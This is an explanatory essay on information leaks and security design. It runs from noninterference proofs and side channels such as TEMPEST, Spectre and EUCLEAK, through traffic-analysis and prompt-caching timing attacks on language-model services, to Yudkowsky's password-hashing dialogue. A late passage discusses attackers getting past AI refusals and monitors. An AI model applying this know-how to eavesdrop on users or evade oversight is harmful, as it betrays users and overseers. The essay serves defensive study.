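| Program | Average leakage | Chance of then guessing the key in one try | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the whole key one time in eight | 8 bits | About 1 in 8 | About 61 bits |
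| Always prints the first eight bits | 8 bits | About 1.4 × 10<sup>−17</sup> | 8 bits |

Neither measure reflects how much harm a leak does. Leaking one bit of a 128-bit key only halves the work of guessing it. But a single bit can also record whether someone is a patient at a particular clinic, and leaking that bit reveals the whole secret.

### Turning a leak into a reach problem

Someone might object that a leak is only another kind of reach. On this view, the TENEX attacker who saw a page fault reached information about the password by an unusual route, which a sufficiently thorough search would have found. A technique called *self-composition* gives the objection some mathematical support. *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk, 2004) describes noninterference as a property of any two executions of a program, and self-composition puts both executions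 inside one larger program.

The verifier makes a second copy of the program and renames its variables, so that the copies can't affect each other. She gives both copies the same public inputs but allows their secrets to differ. Then she asks whether the combined program can reach a state in which the public outputs differ. For the program that prints its secret, the combined version is

$$\textit{out} := h;\quad \textit{out}' := h'.$$

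If *h* is 0 and *h*′ is 1, the combined program ends with *out* ≠ *out*′, so the original program leaks. If the original program always prints 0, the outputs are equal whatever the secrets are. A verifier can therefore check for this leak with an ordinary search for a bad state, here one where the outputs differ.

Clarkson and Schneider extended the method beyond pairs of runs. Suppose a system splits a secret into *k* shares, so that anyone who collects all of them can reconstruct it, and each run outputs one share. If *k* is more than two, no pair of runs need show a problem, but *k* runs together might reveal the whole secret. They proved that if violations of a requirement always show up in at most *k* runs of a system, the requirement is equivalent to an ordinary safety property (one that forbids some bad event) of *k* copies of the system running side by side. Existing tools can then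 handle much of the checking. In a talk, *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, Schneider described how engineers can use self-composition with software that already checks high-level industrial designs.

The method has limits. Two copies of a system with a million states have up to a trillion combined states. Some requirements also have no fixed *k*, such as the requirement that a system never output all the shares of a secret, however many there are. Some versions of noninterference require certain runs to exist to mask others, so no finite set of observed runs could show a violation.

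The most serious limit for security is that the verifier compares only the outputs in her model. Suppose she models CONNECT as a call that returns either "success" or "bad password". With two different passwords and a guess that matches neither, both copies return "bad password", so the check passes. If she adds the page fault as a possible result, the passwords FOX and BOX give different outputs. She would then find the flaw easily, but only after noticing that the attacker can see the page fault.

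Purdue University's lecture notes *Noninterference and Nondeducibility* distinguish a model, which describes what a system does, from a policy, which states its security requirements. Noninterference can express the right policy, but someone still has to include the right observations in the model. The model in the seL4 kernel's confidentiality proof, for example, leaves out timing. Lampson's difficulty about listing every channel therefore remains, but it is now part of building the model.

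The objection is right that the question of whether a system can leak can be translated into a search for a bad state. But that search is over an artificial pair of systems, and the attacker deals with only one. An engineer who lists the files, ports and functions an attacker can reach has no reason to build such a pair unless she is already thinking about leaks. Distinguishing leaks from reachability is useful because it prompts her to compare the two systems.

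### Tampering and loss of service

Asking only the leak question would be just as dangerous. In a payroll system where anyone can change salaries but only people with permission can see them, a stranger could set every salary to zero without learning what anyone earned, so the system may have no leak. Asking the reach question would reveal the problem, because the stranger can get to a function that should be closed to her.

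Noninterference can cover some of this if the groups are swapped. To protect integrity, the owner requires that strangers' actions have no effect on what the payroll department sees. The mathematics is the same as for secrecy, which requires that the department's actions have no effect on what strangers see. Proving only the secrecy version gives no protection against tampering.

Loss of service is harder to express in this way. A login that refuses everyone, whatever they type, satisfies noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider treat availability as a separate kind of requirement. One version is that every request must eventually receive a response, which an auditor could in principle check by examining runs one at a time. Another limits the average response time over all runs, which makes it a hyperproperty even though it has nothing to do with secrets.

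## Leaks found in systems that had been judged secure

A designer can check for leaks only in the channels she has modeled, and several well-studied systems have leaked through channels their designers had not modeled. In most of these cases, the ciphers and access checks still worked as designed.

### A cipher machine read from across the street

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy protected much of their teletypewriter traffic with one-time tapes. Bell Telephone's 131-B2 mixer combined each character of a message with a random character from the tape, and each stretch of tape was used only once. If such a tape is truly random and stays secret, no amount of computation can recover the message from the encrypted text. Bell had assured the military that the mixer was secure.

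In 1943 a researcher testing a mixer in a Bell laboratory happened to notice that an oscilloscope some distance away showed a spike whenever the machine stepped. He examined the spikes and found he could read the message from them. The story comes from *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, a formerly secret article. Schneier (2009) writes in *The Discovery of TEMPEST* that the article was by Jeffrey Friedman and appeared in a 1972 journal of the US National Security Agency (NSA). TEMPEST was the NSA's cover name for the problem.

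The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could exploit such tiny signals outside a laboratory, so it put Bell's engineers in a building about 80 feet from one of its cipher centres in New York. The engineers recorded signals for an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered about 75 percent of the plain text.

Bell then built a modified mixer with shielding against radiated signals and filters for signals that travelled along wires. The Signal Corps rejected it because the shielding practically sealed the machine in a box, which trapped heat and made it hard to maintain and operate, and because every mixer in the field would have had to be returned for modification. Commanders were instead told to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around each centre. If that figure is right, the zone extended only about 50 feet from the centre, less than the distance from which Bell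 had read the messages.

After the war people forgot the problem, until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951 by reading plain text from the same model of mixer a quarter of a mile down its signal line. Filters largely stopped the leak along the wires, but not the radio signals. Engineers tried making all of a teletypewriter's relays operate at once, so that each character produced a single spike instead of five. The height of the spike still varied with the character, so analysts could read it quickly.

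### Kocher's timing attacks

Modern ciphers depend on calculations that would take an attacker far too long, such as recovering the secret exponent *x* from *y*<sup>*x*</sup> mod *n*. This assumes the attacker sees only the inputs and outputs. Cryptographer Paul Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that an attacker who also measures how long the system takes to compute *y*<sup>*x*</sup> mod *n* could recover the entire key. People already knew that timing could leak information, but it was natural to expect only a little, such as how many of the key's bits are 1.

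A simple program computes *y*<sup>*x*</sup> by going through the bits of *x* in order. It squares a running total at every bit and also multiplies it by *y* if the bit is 1. How long each multiplication takes depends slightly on the numbers involved. The total time is therefore

$$T = e + \sum_{i} t_i,$$

where *t<sub>i</sub>* is the time for bit *i* and *e* covers measurement error and overhead. An attacker who knows *y* and the program can guess the first few bits, work out how long those steps should have taken, and subtract the result from each measured time. If the guess is right, she has removed some genuine variation, so the remaining times vary less. If it is wrong, she has subtracted unrelated numbers, and they vary more. The attacker can thus confirm the key piece by piece, much as the TENEX attacker confirmed a password letter by letter.

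On a 120-megahertz Pentium, the calculation took about 0.42 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.000235 seconds, less than a thousandth of the total. Kocher nevertheless found that with 250 timings, an attacker could pick the right guess for a step over a wrong one about 88 percent of the time. After a wrong guess, later guesses stop reducing the variation in the timings, so the attacker can notice the mistake and go back to correct it.

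Kocher's preferred repair is called *blinding*. Before each calculation, the system multiplies *y* by a secret random number *v*, and afterwards it multiplies the result by a correcting factor *u* chosen so that *v*<sup>*x*</sup>*u* = 1 mod *n*. The answer is unchanged:

$$(yv)^x\,u = y^x\,(v^x u) = y^x \pmod n.$$

The time now depends on *yv*, which the attacker doesn't know, so she can't make the predictions she needs. Blinding adds only two squarings and two multiplications per calculation. Kocher noted that it doesn't provably prevent timing attacks, since someone could maliciously design a program whose overall pattern of times still revealed the key.

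### Spectre

Programs rely on the processor to carry out their safety checks, but the processor often has to wait for data from memory before it knows the result of a check. To save time, it guesses the result and continues, which engineers call *speculative execution*. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the work and restores its earlier state. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains that designers had assumed these errors did not affect security because the processor undid them.

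When a processor discards work done on a wrong prediction, it doesn't undo all the effects. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and the discarded work changes what the cache holds. Suppose a program lets an attacker read from a list after checking that the position she requests is within it. If she makes many valid requests, the processor begins to predict that the check will succeed. She then requests a position outside the list, where a secret is stored. While it waits for the check, the processor reads the secret and uses its value to choose another location to read. When the check fails, the processor discards both results, but the data from the second location stays in the cache. By timing which locations are quick to read, the attacker can infer the secret.

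The program never outputs the forbidden data, and its official results are the same whatever the secret is. But the secret does affect the contents of the cache, which programmers' usual model of the processor leaves out. Kocher and colleagues used the technique to read the whole memory of a test program, and a JavaScript version read data from the browser running it. They confirmed the flaw on Intel, AMD and ARM-based processors, which are used in billions of devices. The attack breaks secrecy but not integrity, because an attacker can read memory but not change it.

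A program can block speculation after every check, but this would make it much slower. Protecting only the security-critical routines isn't enough, because an attacker can use other code in the same program. Keeping discarded work out of the cache isn't enough either, because the speed of that work can affect the timing of other operations, which the attacker can measure. Kocher and colleagues concluded that virtually any observable effect of speculative execution could leak secrets. They called the available software fixes stopgaps and wanted processor makers to specify what their chips may reveal.

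Spectre also undermined earlier repairs. Cryptographers had written programs to avoid leaks through the cache, but had considered only the instructions the processor officially executed. Researchers kept finding new versions of the attack, and *Penetrating Shields* (2023) describes "a plethora" of them.

### EUCLEAK

Secure elements are small chips that store cryptographic keys and use them without revealing them. Passports, bank cards and login tokens contain them, so a thief may well have physical access to the chip. Independent laboratories evaluate these chips under an international scheme called Common Criteria, and the highest levels include attempts to extract the keys. Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers, supplied a cryptographic library with its chips. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) reports that a leak in this library went unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level certification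 evaluations.

The leak was in a common method of signing messages, ECDSA. For each signature, the chip picks a fresh random number *k*, which must remain secret. If *x* is the long-term key, *h* is a number computed from the message, and *r* and *s* are the two parts of the signature, then

$$s = k^{-1}(h + xr) \bmod q \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x = r^{-1}(sk - h) \bmod q.$$

Anyone who has the message and the signature knows everything on the right except *k*, so learning *k* once is enough to compute the key. To produce *s*, the chip calculated *k*<sup>−1</sup>, and how long the steps of that calculation took depended on the number being inverted. Roche measured these times from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

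Infineon had anticipated attacks on this calculation. The library blinded *k* by first multiplying it by a random number, as Kocher had recommended for the inputs to exponentiation, but the random number was too small to hide *k*. Infineon told Roche that its fix makes the random number as long as the others in the calculation.

Roche extracted a key that would allow someone to clone a YubiKey 5Ci, a popular login token. An attacker has to obtain the token, open its case and take measurements for a few minutes with expensive equipment. Roche therefore advised people to keep using their tokens, which still protect them against the much more common danger of fake login pages. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released the new version in May 2024. Older YubiKeys remain vulnerable because their owners can't update the firmware.

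The 80 evaluations can't have been 80 independent chances to find the flaw, each with a reasonable probability of success. Even if each had only a 5 percent chance, the probability that they would all miss it is

$$0.95^{80} \approx 0.017,$$

or less than 2 percent. More likely, the evaluators shared a belief that this type of calculation was safe. Roche quotes an earlier research paper that considered the same general method safe because nobody had published an attack on it.

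### Encrypted conversations with language models

Chatbots usually send a reply in pieces as they generate it. The pieces contain one or more *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Encryption hides the text, but the usual methods preserve its length:

$$\text{size of encrypted piece} = \text{size of original piece} + \text{a constant}.$$

Someone watching the connection, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can therefore see how long each piece of the reply is and when it arrives. Weiss and colleagues showed in 2024 that another language model could reconstruct plausible versions of the reply from the lengths of individual tokens. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, responded by adding a random amount of padding to each piece.

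Sending several tokens together hides their individual lengths but does not remove the leak. In *Whisper Leak*, the Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to identify the topic of a conversation rather than its words. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and put each version to 28 commercial models 100 times. They also asked up to 11,716 unrelated questions once each. They then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces, and tested them on phrasings of the money-laundering question held back from training.

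For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98 percent on a measure where 100 means finding every target without a false alarm and random guessing would score about 50. The best classifiers scored 71 and 78 percent against Amazon's Nova models, which were among the most resistant, and between 82 and 84 percent against Google's Gemini models.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms at all. This is much less certain than the first result. Suppose a classifier had raised no false alarms on any of the 11,716 unrelated questions. By the rule for failure-free tests, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3/11,716, or one in 3,900. That would produce about 2.6 false alarms for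 every target conversation, of which the eavesdropper catches only 0.2 on average, so the share of her alarms that were correct could be as low as

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 2.6} \approx 7\%.$$

McDonald and Bar Or recommend caution about these projections. They also point out that a real eavesdropper might do better than they did, since she could collect more data and watch the same person over several conversations.

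McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025, and OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding. In a test on one Microsoft-hosted model, padding reduced the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. They think this probably removes the practical risk from current methods, though the score is still high enough that a better classifier might restore the risk.

### Prompts that another user has already sent

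Language-model services can also leak information through the time they take to begin a reply. If a new prompt starts with the same text as a recent one, a provider can reuse the work it has already done on that text. This reuse, called *prompt caching*, makes the reply start sooner. If customers share a cache, one customer can infer from a fast reply that another recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

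In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt whose first 95 percent was identical. They compared 250 reply times from such pairs with 250 from entirely new prompts. If the difference was too large to be plausibly due to chance, the provider was caching prompts.

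Timing tests detected prompt caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI, customers in different organizations shared a cache for at least one model. For six of the seven, the timings distinguished cached prompts from new ones imperfectly, with scores between 0.70 and 0.90 when measured from the customer's side or the server's, where 0.5 is roughly chance. Replicate's server reported times that separated them completely. The experiment didn't recover anyone's private messages. To learn about a real prompt, an attacker would have to guess a long stretch of its opening exactly, which is easier for a standard form than for a personal letter.

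The timing also let Gu and colleagues infer the general architecture of an OpenAI model, which the company had not disclosed, because only some kinds of model can reuse work on prompts that begin alike but end differently. After they reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations. Customers can still reuse their own work, which keeps most of the speed, but the provider has to repeat work when two organizations send the same text.

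### Three kinds of repair

The simplest repair is to hide the signal in noise, for example by adding random delays or padding. An attacker can average the noise away if she collects enough measurements. The noise in an average of *n* measurements shrinks as 1/√*n*, so if the noise is 100 times larger, she needs 100<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000, times as many measurements. In Kocher's example, an attack that needed 1,000 timings would need ten million after the designer added random delays with a standard deviation of one second. But the average delay would have to be several seconds, which few users would accept. For language models, adding fake pieces to a reply doesn't slow it down but typically doubles or triples the traffic.

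A better repair makes the signal independent of the secret, so averaging doesn't help the attacker. Blinding with a large enough random number does this, and so does a calculation that always takes the same time. Such a calculation is often slower, because every case must take as long as the slowest. Independence can also be hard to achieve. In the 1950s engineers tried a ten-wire system that was supposed to make every character's radio signal identical, but they couldn't keep the wires balanced. Even a successful repair protects only the signals the designer considered. Kocher noted that if a program finishes early and then waits before returning its answer, the computer's power use may still show when it finished.

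The third approach is to accept that there may be unknown leaks and limit how much can get out altogether. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced limits on outbound bandwidth to protect its model weights, the very large sets of numbers that a model consists of. If a secret has size *S* and data can leave at no more than a rate *R*, stealing it takes at least

$$t = \frac{S}{R}.$$

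If a connection were limited to one megabyte a second, for example, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to leave, which would give the owner time to notice. The owner doesn't need to know which program is sending the data or how it is disguised. But a 32-byte cryptographic key would leave in 32 millionths of a second, so the limit protects only large secrets. It also slows down legitimate transfers, and it doesn't stop data from leaving by another route, such as a radio signal or a stolen disk.

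| Repair | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the signal | Delay or extra traffic | More measurements can average out the noise |
| Make it independent of the secret | Slower or more complicated operation | Covers only the signals the designer considered |
| Limit the total outflow | Slower legitimate transfers | Small secrets still fit through, and other routes remain open |

A designer can get some of the benefit of a limit by replacing a small secret often. Kocher's attack fails if the system uses a new exponent for each calculation, because the attacker can't combine what she learns from different calculations.

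The repairs work best together, because nobody can show that a list of channels is complete. Even a proof covers only the channels in its model. The NSA's list kept growing. Bell had identified three kinds of emission from its mixer. Later investigators found that the power supply of some cipher machines fluctuated with the number of rotors moving, and then that microphones could pick up enough of a machine's sound to reveal what it was processing. Ordinary soundproofing made eavesdropping easier, because it reduced the echoes.

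Leaks also come from new features. Speculative execution, prompt caching and sending replies piece by piece all make computers seem faster, and each created a new leak. Kocher and colleagues blame the industry's long focus on performance for many such flaws. A designer looking for the next leak could therefore start where a system saves time and check whether the time saved depends on a secret.

### Leaks that nobody reports

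We can't estimate from these cases how often systems judged secure leak, because in each one someone found the leak and eventually made it public. An intelligence service that finds a leak has good reason to keep it secret. In 1962 an American officer in Japan discovered a concealed antenna about a hundred feet from his cipher centre, and it had disappeared by the next day. People outside the organization that put it there may never know what it recorded.

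Some leaks stay hidden because researchers give up. Roche abandoned the EUCLEAK project in the summer of 2023, and if he hadn't returned to it early in 2024, this leak might still be unknown. Systems that withstand serious attacks are also missing from the record, because a researcher who spends two years on a chip and finds nothing has little to publish.

Studies that choose their targets in advance and report all the results avoid part of this problem. McDonald and Bar Or include the models that resisted their classifiers, and Gu and colleagues list the nine providers where they found no caching. Those nine results are only weak evidence that the providers did no caching. Gu and colleagues allowed each test only a one in 100 million chance of a false alarm, so they could easily have missed a cache that saved only a little time.

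## Yudkowsky's account of doubting assumptions instead of outguessing attackers

If a designer can't list every way a secret could leak, she can sometimes build the system so that it doesn't store the secret. Yudkowsky's main example of the deeper half of the security mindset is a login that works without storing passwords. The example comes from MIRI's first 2017 dialogue, in which Coral, a security professional, mostly speaks for Yudkowsky, and Amber, a philanthropist, questions her.

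### Optimization pressure and three levels of caution

Amber concludes from Coral's count of 10<sup>2400</sup> inputs that security is hard because an opponent may be cleverer than the programmer. Coral calls this almost right. The opponent's cleverness makes no difference if the system has no way to misbehave. When a system does have a few rare ways to misbehave, the danger comes from anything that systematically selects for them. Yudkowsky calls this selection *optimization*. Attackers do it on purpose, but people with no bad intentions can do it too.

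Suppose a website demands a capital letter, a digit and a punctuation mark in every password. A user who wants something easy to remember starts with "rainbow" and changes it until the form accepts it, perhaps ending with "rA1nbow!", an example from the dialogue. Thousands of other users are also looking for the easiest password that passes the check, so many of them will settle on similar ones, and an attacker can try those first.

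Coral sorts people into three levels. At the bottom are "happy innocents", who picture how their system works and never ask how it might fail. Her example is the amateur who invents a cipher by repeating a password until it is as long as the message, then combining the two with XOR, an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Writing *m* for the message, *k* for the repeated password and *c* for the result,

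$$c = m \oplus k \quad\Longrightarrow\quad k = c \oplus m.$$

Anyone who guesses that a letter begins "Dear Customer" can therefore recover the first 13 characters of *k*, which probably include the whole password. If someone asks the inventor what could go wrong, he may answer that an owner who loses the password will never get the data back, because the cipher is too strong.

The next level is ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and blocking each one. Above that is the skill Amber suggests calling "deep security", a name Coral accepts without much enthusiasm. Someone with this skill sees a system's security as resting on a *safety-story*, the chain of reasoning for why the system is safe, and tries to remove assumptions from that reasoning. Yudkowsky says the division into two levels is his own, but that working security professionals already practise both.

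### From a hidden password file to a one-way hash

A login has to compare what a visitor types with some record of the right password. The dialogue considers four ways to protect that record:

| Design | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Put the passwords in a specially protected file | No attacker reads the file |
| Encrypt the file and keep the key elsewhere on the machine | No attacker reads both the file and the key |
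| Encrypt that key with another key, and so on up to seven keys | No attacker reads the file and all seven keys |
| Store only a one-way hash of each password | No attacker can work back from a hash to a password |

Amber likes the second design because a thief would have to steal two things. Coral replies by proposing seven keys, which even Amber finds silly, though she can't say why. It's silly because the thefts aren't independent, the same problem that defeated the boiler's two safeguards. An attacker who has read both the encrypted file and an encrypted key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and the other keys are on the same disk.

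Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the attacker already has the encrypted file and has one chance in ten of stealing each key separately. Suppose also that, with probability *q*, the machine has a bug that exposes the whole disk. With *n* keys, her chance of getting them all is

$$P = q + (1-q)\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^n.$$

Coral adds that more complicated code is more likely to contain such a bug. The last column therefore uses an assumed *q* that starts at 1 percent and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each additional key.

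| Keys | Independent thefts (*q* = 0) | Shared bug (*q* = 1%) | Shared bug that grows likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 1.0% | 2.2% |

If the thefts were independent, the seventh key would make the attacker's task ten times harder. If the keys share a bug, it adds almost no security, and if its own code adds to the risk, it makes the system less secure.

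With a one-way hash, the server hashes the password a visitor types and compares the result with the stored hash. The encrypted designs all require the server to be able to recover the password, which an attacker might trick it into doing, but a server that stores only hashes cannot recover it. The safety-story no longer needs the assumption that nobody reads the file. Coral would still protect the file, but only as a second line of defence in case the hash function turns out to be weak.

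This assumption can fail with no attacker involved. Morris (1979), in a paper written with Ken Thompson, recalls an afternoon on CTSS, an early time-sharing system at MIT, when one administrator was editing the password file while another was editing the daily login message. A software error swapped their temporary files, and for a time every terminal printed the password file when someone logged in. Accounts of the incident date it anywhere from the early 1960s to 1965, according to slides from Openwall, a computer security project. Someone trying to predict what thieves would do would probably not have foreseen this accident, but it would have done much less damage if the file had contained hashes.

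### What a thief can do with the hashes

An attacker who steals the hashes can guess a password, hash the guess and look for a match. Morris and Thompson, whom Openwall quotes, found that one such trial took about 1.25 milliseconds on a PDP-11/70, a computer of the 1970s. At that speed, she could go through all 309 million six-letter lowercase passwords in

$$26^6 \times 0.00125 \text{ seconds} \approx 4.5 \text{ days}.$$

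Herley's six-letter password at an online retailer lasted fifteen years, but an attacker who stole a file with hashes like these would have cracked it.

Morris and Thompson also pointed out that checking a guess against every hash in a file takes hardly longer than checking it against one. A salt prevents this by forcing the attacker to repeat the calculation for each user. Yudkowsky recommends salting in case someone gets a weak password past the system's checks. Salting slows an attack on all users at once, but it does little to protect a particular user whose password is "password".

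Coral concedes that hashing also leaves the password briefly exposed in the server's memory. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's dialogue, a reader called daozaich, who used to work in computer security, suggested a way to avoid this. The server would store *v*, a slow hash of the password and salt. At each login it would send the salt and a random number *n*, and the browser would return a hash of *n* and *v*. The password would never reach the server, and an eavesdropper couldn't reuse the browser's response because *n* changes every time.

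But anyone who steals *v* can compute the right answer without knowing the password. The scheme no longer assumes that nobody reads the server's memory, and once again assumes that nobody reads the file. daozaich saw the same weakness in another version of his design and proposed having the browser turn the password into a pair of keys. The server would store only the public key, and the browser would prove that it has the secret one. Someone who stole the public keys would still have to guess passwords to use them. Checking whether a defence has removed an assumption or only replaced it with another is a large part of what Yudkowsky means by deep security.

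### A safety-story without words such as "enough"

Amber asks how someone could train this skill, and Coral offers an exercise she calls "screwy" and probably useless. The student writes down the safety-story, checks that it includes every factual assumption, and asks herself whether she really believes each one. The assumptions must describe the world neutrally, without mentioning what the designer wants.

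Amber finds this surprisingly hard. She starts with "the login system works to keep out attackers", which assumes the conclusion. Coral then asks why an attacker would fail to guess a password. Amber says the password is too hard to guess, then that it has high enough entropy, then that it has sufficient entropy. "Fail", "too hard", "enough" and "sufficient" all describe the facts by comparing them with what Amber wants, so none of them can be checked. Coral's version has four statements that can:

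1. Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy.
2. The system rejects attempts less than one second apart.
3. The attacker keeps trying for less than a month.
4. The attacker uses fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

If the one-second limit applies to each connection, a 30-day month allows at most

$$300{,}000 \times 30 \times 86{,}400 \approx 7.8 \times 10^{11} \text{ tries},$$

which is under the trillion that Coral had first proposed as a limit. If each password is equally likely to be any of 2<sup>50</sup> possibilities, the chance that the attacker guesses a given one is at most

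$$\frac{7.8 \times 10^{11}}{2^{50}} \approx 0.0007,$$

or about 0.07 percent.

Overestimating the passwords' entropy would matter much more than underestimating the attacker's persistence. Her chance would rise to only about 0.7 percent if she persisted for ten months instead of one, but to about 71 percent if the passwords had 40 bits of entropy instead of 50.

The 50-bit assumption is also the hardest to believe, because people choose their own passwords. Entropy is a property of how someone chooses a password, so the website can't measure it from the password itself. An average of 50 bits wouldn't be enough either. If half the users choose "password" and the rest use random strings with 100 bits of entropy, the entropy of a user's password is 51 bits, but an attacker's first guess is right half the time. The assumption should be about min-entropy, which depends on the likeliest password.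 A designer could make it true by having the website generate the passwords. For example, five words picked at random from a list of 2,048 give 55 bits.

The list also leaves out the assumption that every guess goes through the login. An attacker with a stolen file of hashes can guess on her own computers, where nobody limits her to one try a second. At a billion guesses a second, she could try all 2<sup>50</sup> passwords in 13 days. With a hash function 100,000 times slower, the search would take more than 3,500 years. Yudkowsky's first line of defence is a login that stays secure when somebody reads the disk, and in that case the limits on time and connections no longer protect the passwords. Security then depends on the slowness of the hash and the 50 bits, which makes the 50-bit assumption the weakest part of the story.

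The exercise can therefore expose a doubtful statement, but it doesn't guarantee a complete list. It can also suggest better designs. daozaich wrote that 30 bits are often enough for a user's password if the login limits the rate of guessing. With 300,000 connections, an attacker could try all 2<sup>30</sup> passwords in an hour. If the login instead allowed one try a second on each *account*, regardless of the number of connections, trying them all would take her 34 years. The designer would no longer need to assume anything about how many connections an attacker has, though an attacker could now use up Alice's tries and lock her out.

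### The principles of 1975

Much of this advice is far older than the dialogue. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. The first, "economy of mechanism", is to keep the design as simple and small as possible. They reasoned that ordinary use doesn't reveal mistakes that allow unwanted access, so someone has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is only practical if it is small.

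Yudkowsky applies the same idea to reasoning about a system. When Amber suggests that a good defence makes the system simpler, Coral again says she is almost right, but that hashing simplifies the argument that the system is secure. A salted, slow hash is more complicated than a plain list of passwords, but the argument for its security is shorter. Yudkowsky also warns against taking simplicity too far, since two true assumptions are better than one false one.

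Another of the principles, "fail-safe defaults" or denial by default, is that a system should refuse access unless a rule permits it. A designer who lists forbidden actions has to think of all of them, but if she lists permitted actions instead and forgets one, a legitimate user is blocked and complains. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares the idea to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in. Yudkowsky makes the same argument for listing approved actions, and Felten's advice about donotreply.com is similar, because neither relies on the designer to foresee what will go wrong.

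A third principle, "separation of privilege", favours a lock that needs two keys over a lock that needs one. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of slides, illustrates it with two people who must both agree to launch a missile. Two officers can be much more independent than two files on the same disk, so the principle may support Amber less than it seems to.

Knowing these principles doesn't ensure that a design is sound. Three years after the paper, Schroeder and Needham published the protocol that Lowe later broke. Yudkowsky calls such brief advice "platitudes" and doubts that it can turn anyone into a good designer. John_Maxwell, a LessWrong reader who had just taken a course in computer security, thought this was unfair to security principles. He saw them as something between a checklist and a set of prompts for breaking a creative block, and said he would collect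 them with examples to reread when stuck.

### A difference in kind or in degree

Amber never quite accepts that ordinary paranoia and deep security are different kinds of thinking, and suspects that the deep ideas are just cleverer. Coral admits that the boundary is fuzzy but insists that it exists. John_Maxwell sided with Amber, pointing out that the exam scores in his course had a single peak, whereas one might expect two if people either had the ability or lacked it.

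The exam is weak evidence because two equally large groups with normally distributed scores and the same spread produce a single peak unless their averages differ by more than two standard deviations. The exam may also not have tested deep security at all. But Yudkowsky has no better evidence for his view, and readers disagree about how to classify his examples. He uses donotreply.com to illustrate the deeper skill, while a reader called AlexMennen considered the attack straightforward and the companies' oversight a failure of ordinary paranoia.

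The distinction is clearer when applied to defences instead of people. A designer can ask whether a defence makes an assumption less likely to fail or makes it unnecessary. Hiding the password file makes it less likely that the assumption "nobody will read this file" will fail. Hashing makes that assumption unnecessary if the password is long and random, because it no longer matters whether anyone reads the file. If the password is "rainbow", hashing only delays the thief, so the difference between the two defences is one of degree.

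John_Maxwell also thought Yudkowsky undervalued ordinary paranoia, which most organizations lack. He had worked for a company whose site was compromised through cross-site scripting, which makes visitors' browsers run an attacker's code. One of its engineers had used the standard print function on a web page instead of a special version that removes such code. The company could have caught this by searching its programs for the standard function. However, his example supports both ordinary paranoia and doubting assumptions. A search would have let the company fix existing mistakes, while making the safe version the standard one would have spared engineers from having to remember to use it.

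### One solid defence or many layers

Coral wants each system to have a primary defence that is "supposed to just work", with any others behind it in case it fails. She compares the alternative to an amateur who applies twenty homemade codes in sequence, in the hope that at least one is good. An intern at the NSA, she says, would break the lot in an afternoon. This is easy to show for the XOR cipher. Applying it with twenty passwords of the same length gives

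$$c = m \oplus k_1 \oplus k_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus k_{20} = m \oplus K, \qquad K = k_1 \oplus k_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus k_{20}.$$

*K* is just another repeating string of that length, so breaking twenty layers takes no more work than breaking one.

Layers help when they fail independently. A LessWrong reader called niconiconi gave the example of Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a key among several trustees, and counted it as deep security too. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a random straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each trustee gets one point on the line. Any two trustees can draw the line and find the key, but one point alone is compatible with every possible key. If the trustees have nothing in common, robbing one doesn't help a thief rob another.

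A more serious challenge comes from the view that designers should "assume breach", that is, plan for an attacker who has already got past some of the defences. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, argues for much of this view in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a January 2025 post on the blog Windows on Theory, though he doesn't use the phrase. He writes that no single insight will solve AI safety, just as none solved computer security, and that both need many imperfect layers. He also considers detection more important than prevention, and quotes Lampson, a former colleague, as saying that a house's alarm, not its lock, protects it from burglars.

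Barak's reason is that prevention and detection give the advantage to different sides. Suppose that an AI model refuses 99 percent of attempts to extract dangerous information. An attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

If a monitor notices only 5 percent of attempts, her chance of making all 100 unnoticed is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%.$$

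Both figures depend on the attempts being independent. If she finds a way of asking that the monitor never detects, she can repeat it without adding to her risk of being caught.

Detection also works only when the defender can observe the attack. An attacker who guesses passwords against stolen hashes does so on her own computers, where the website can't detect the guesses. The customer in Lampson's confinement problem would have no warning of a leak either. In these cases the defence has to work without anyone noticing the attack. Barak himself calls prevention essential.

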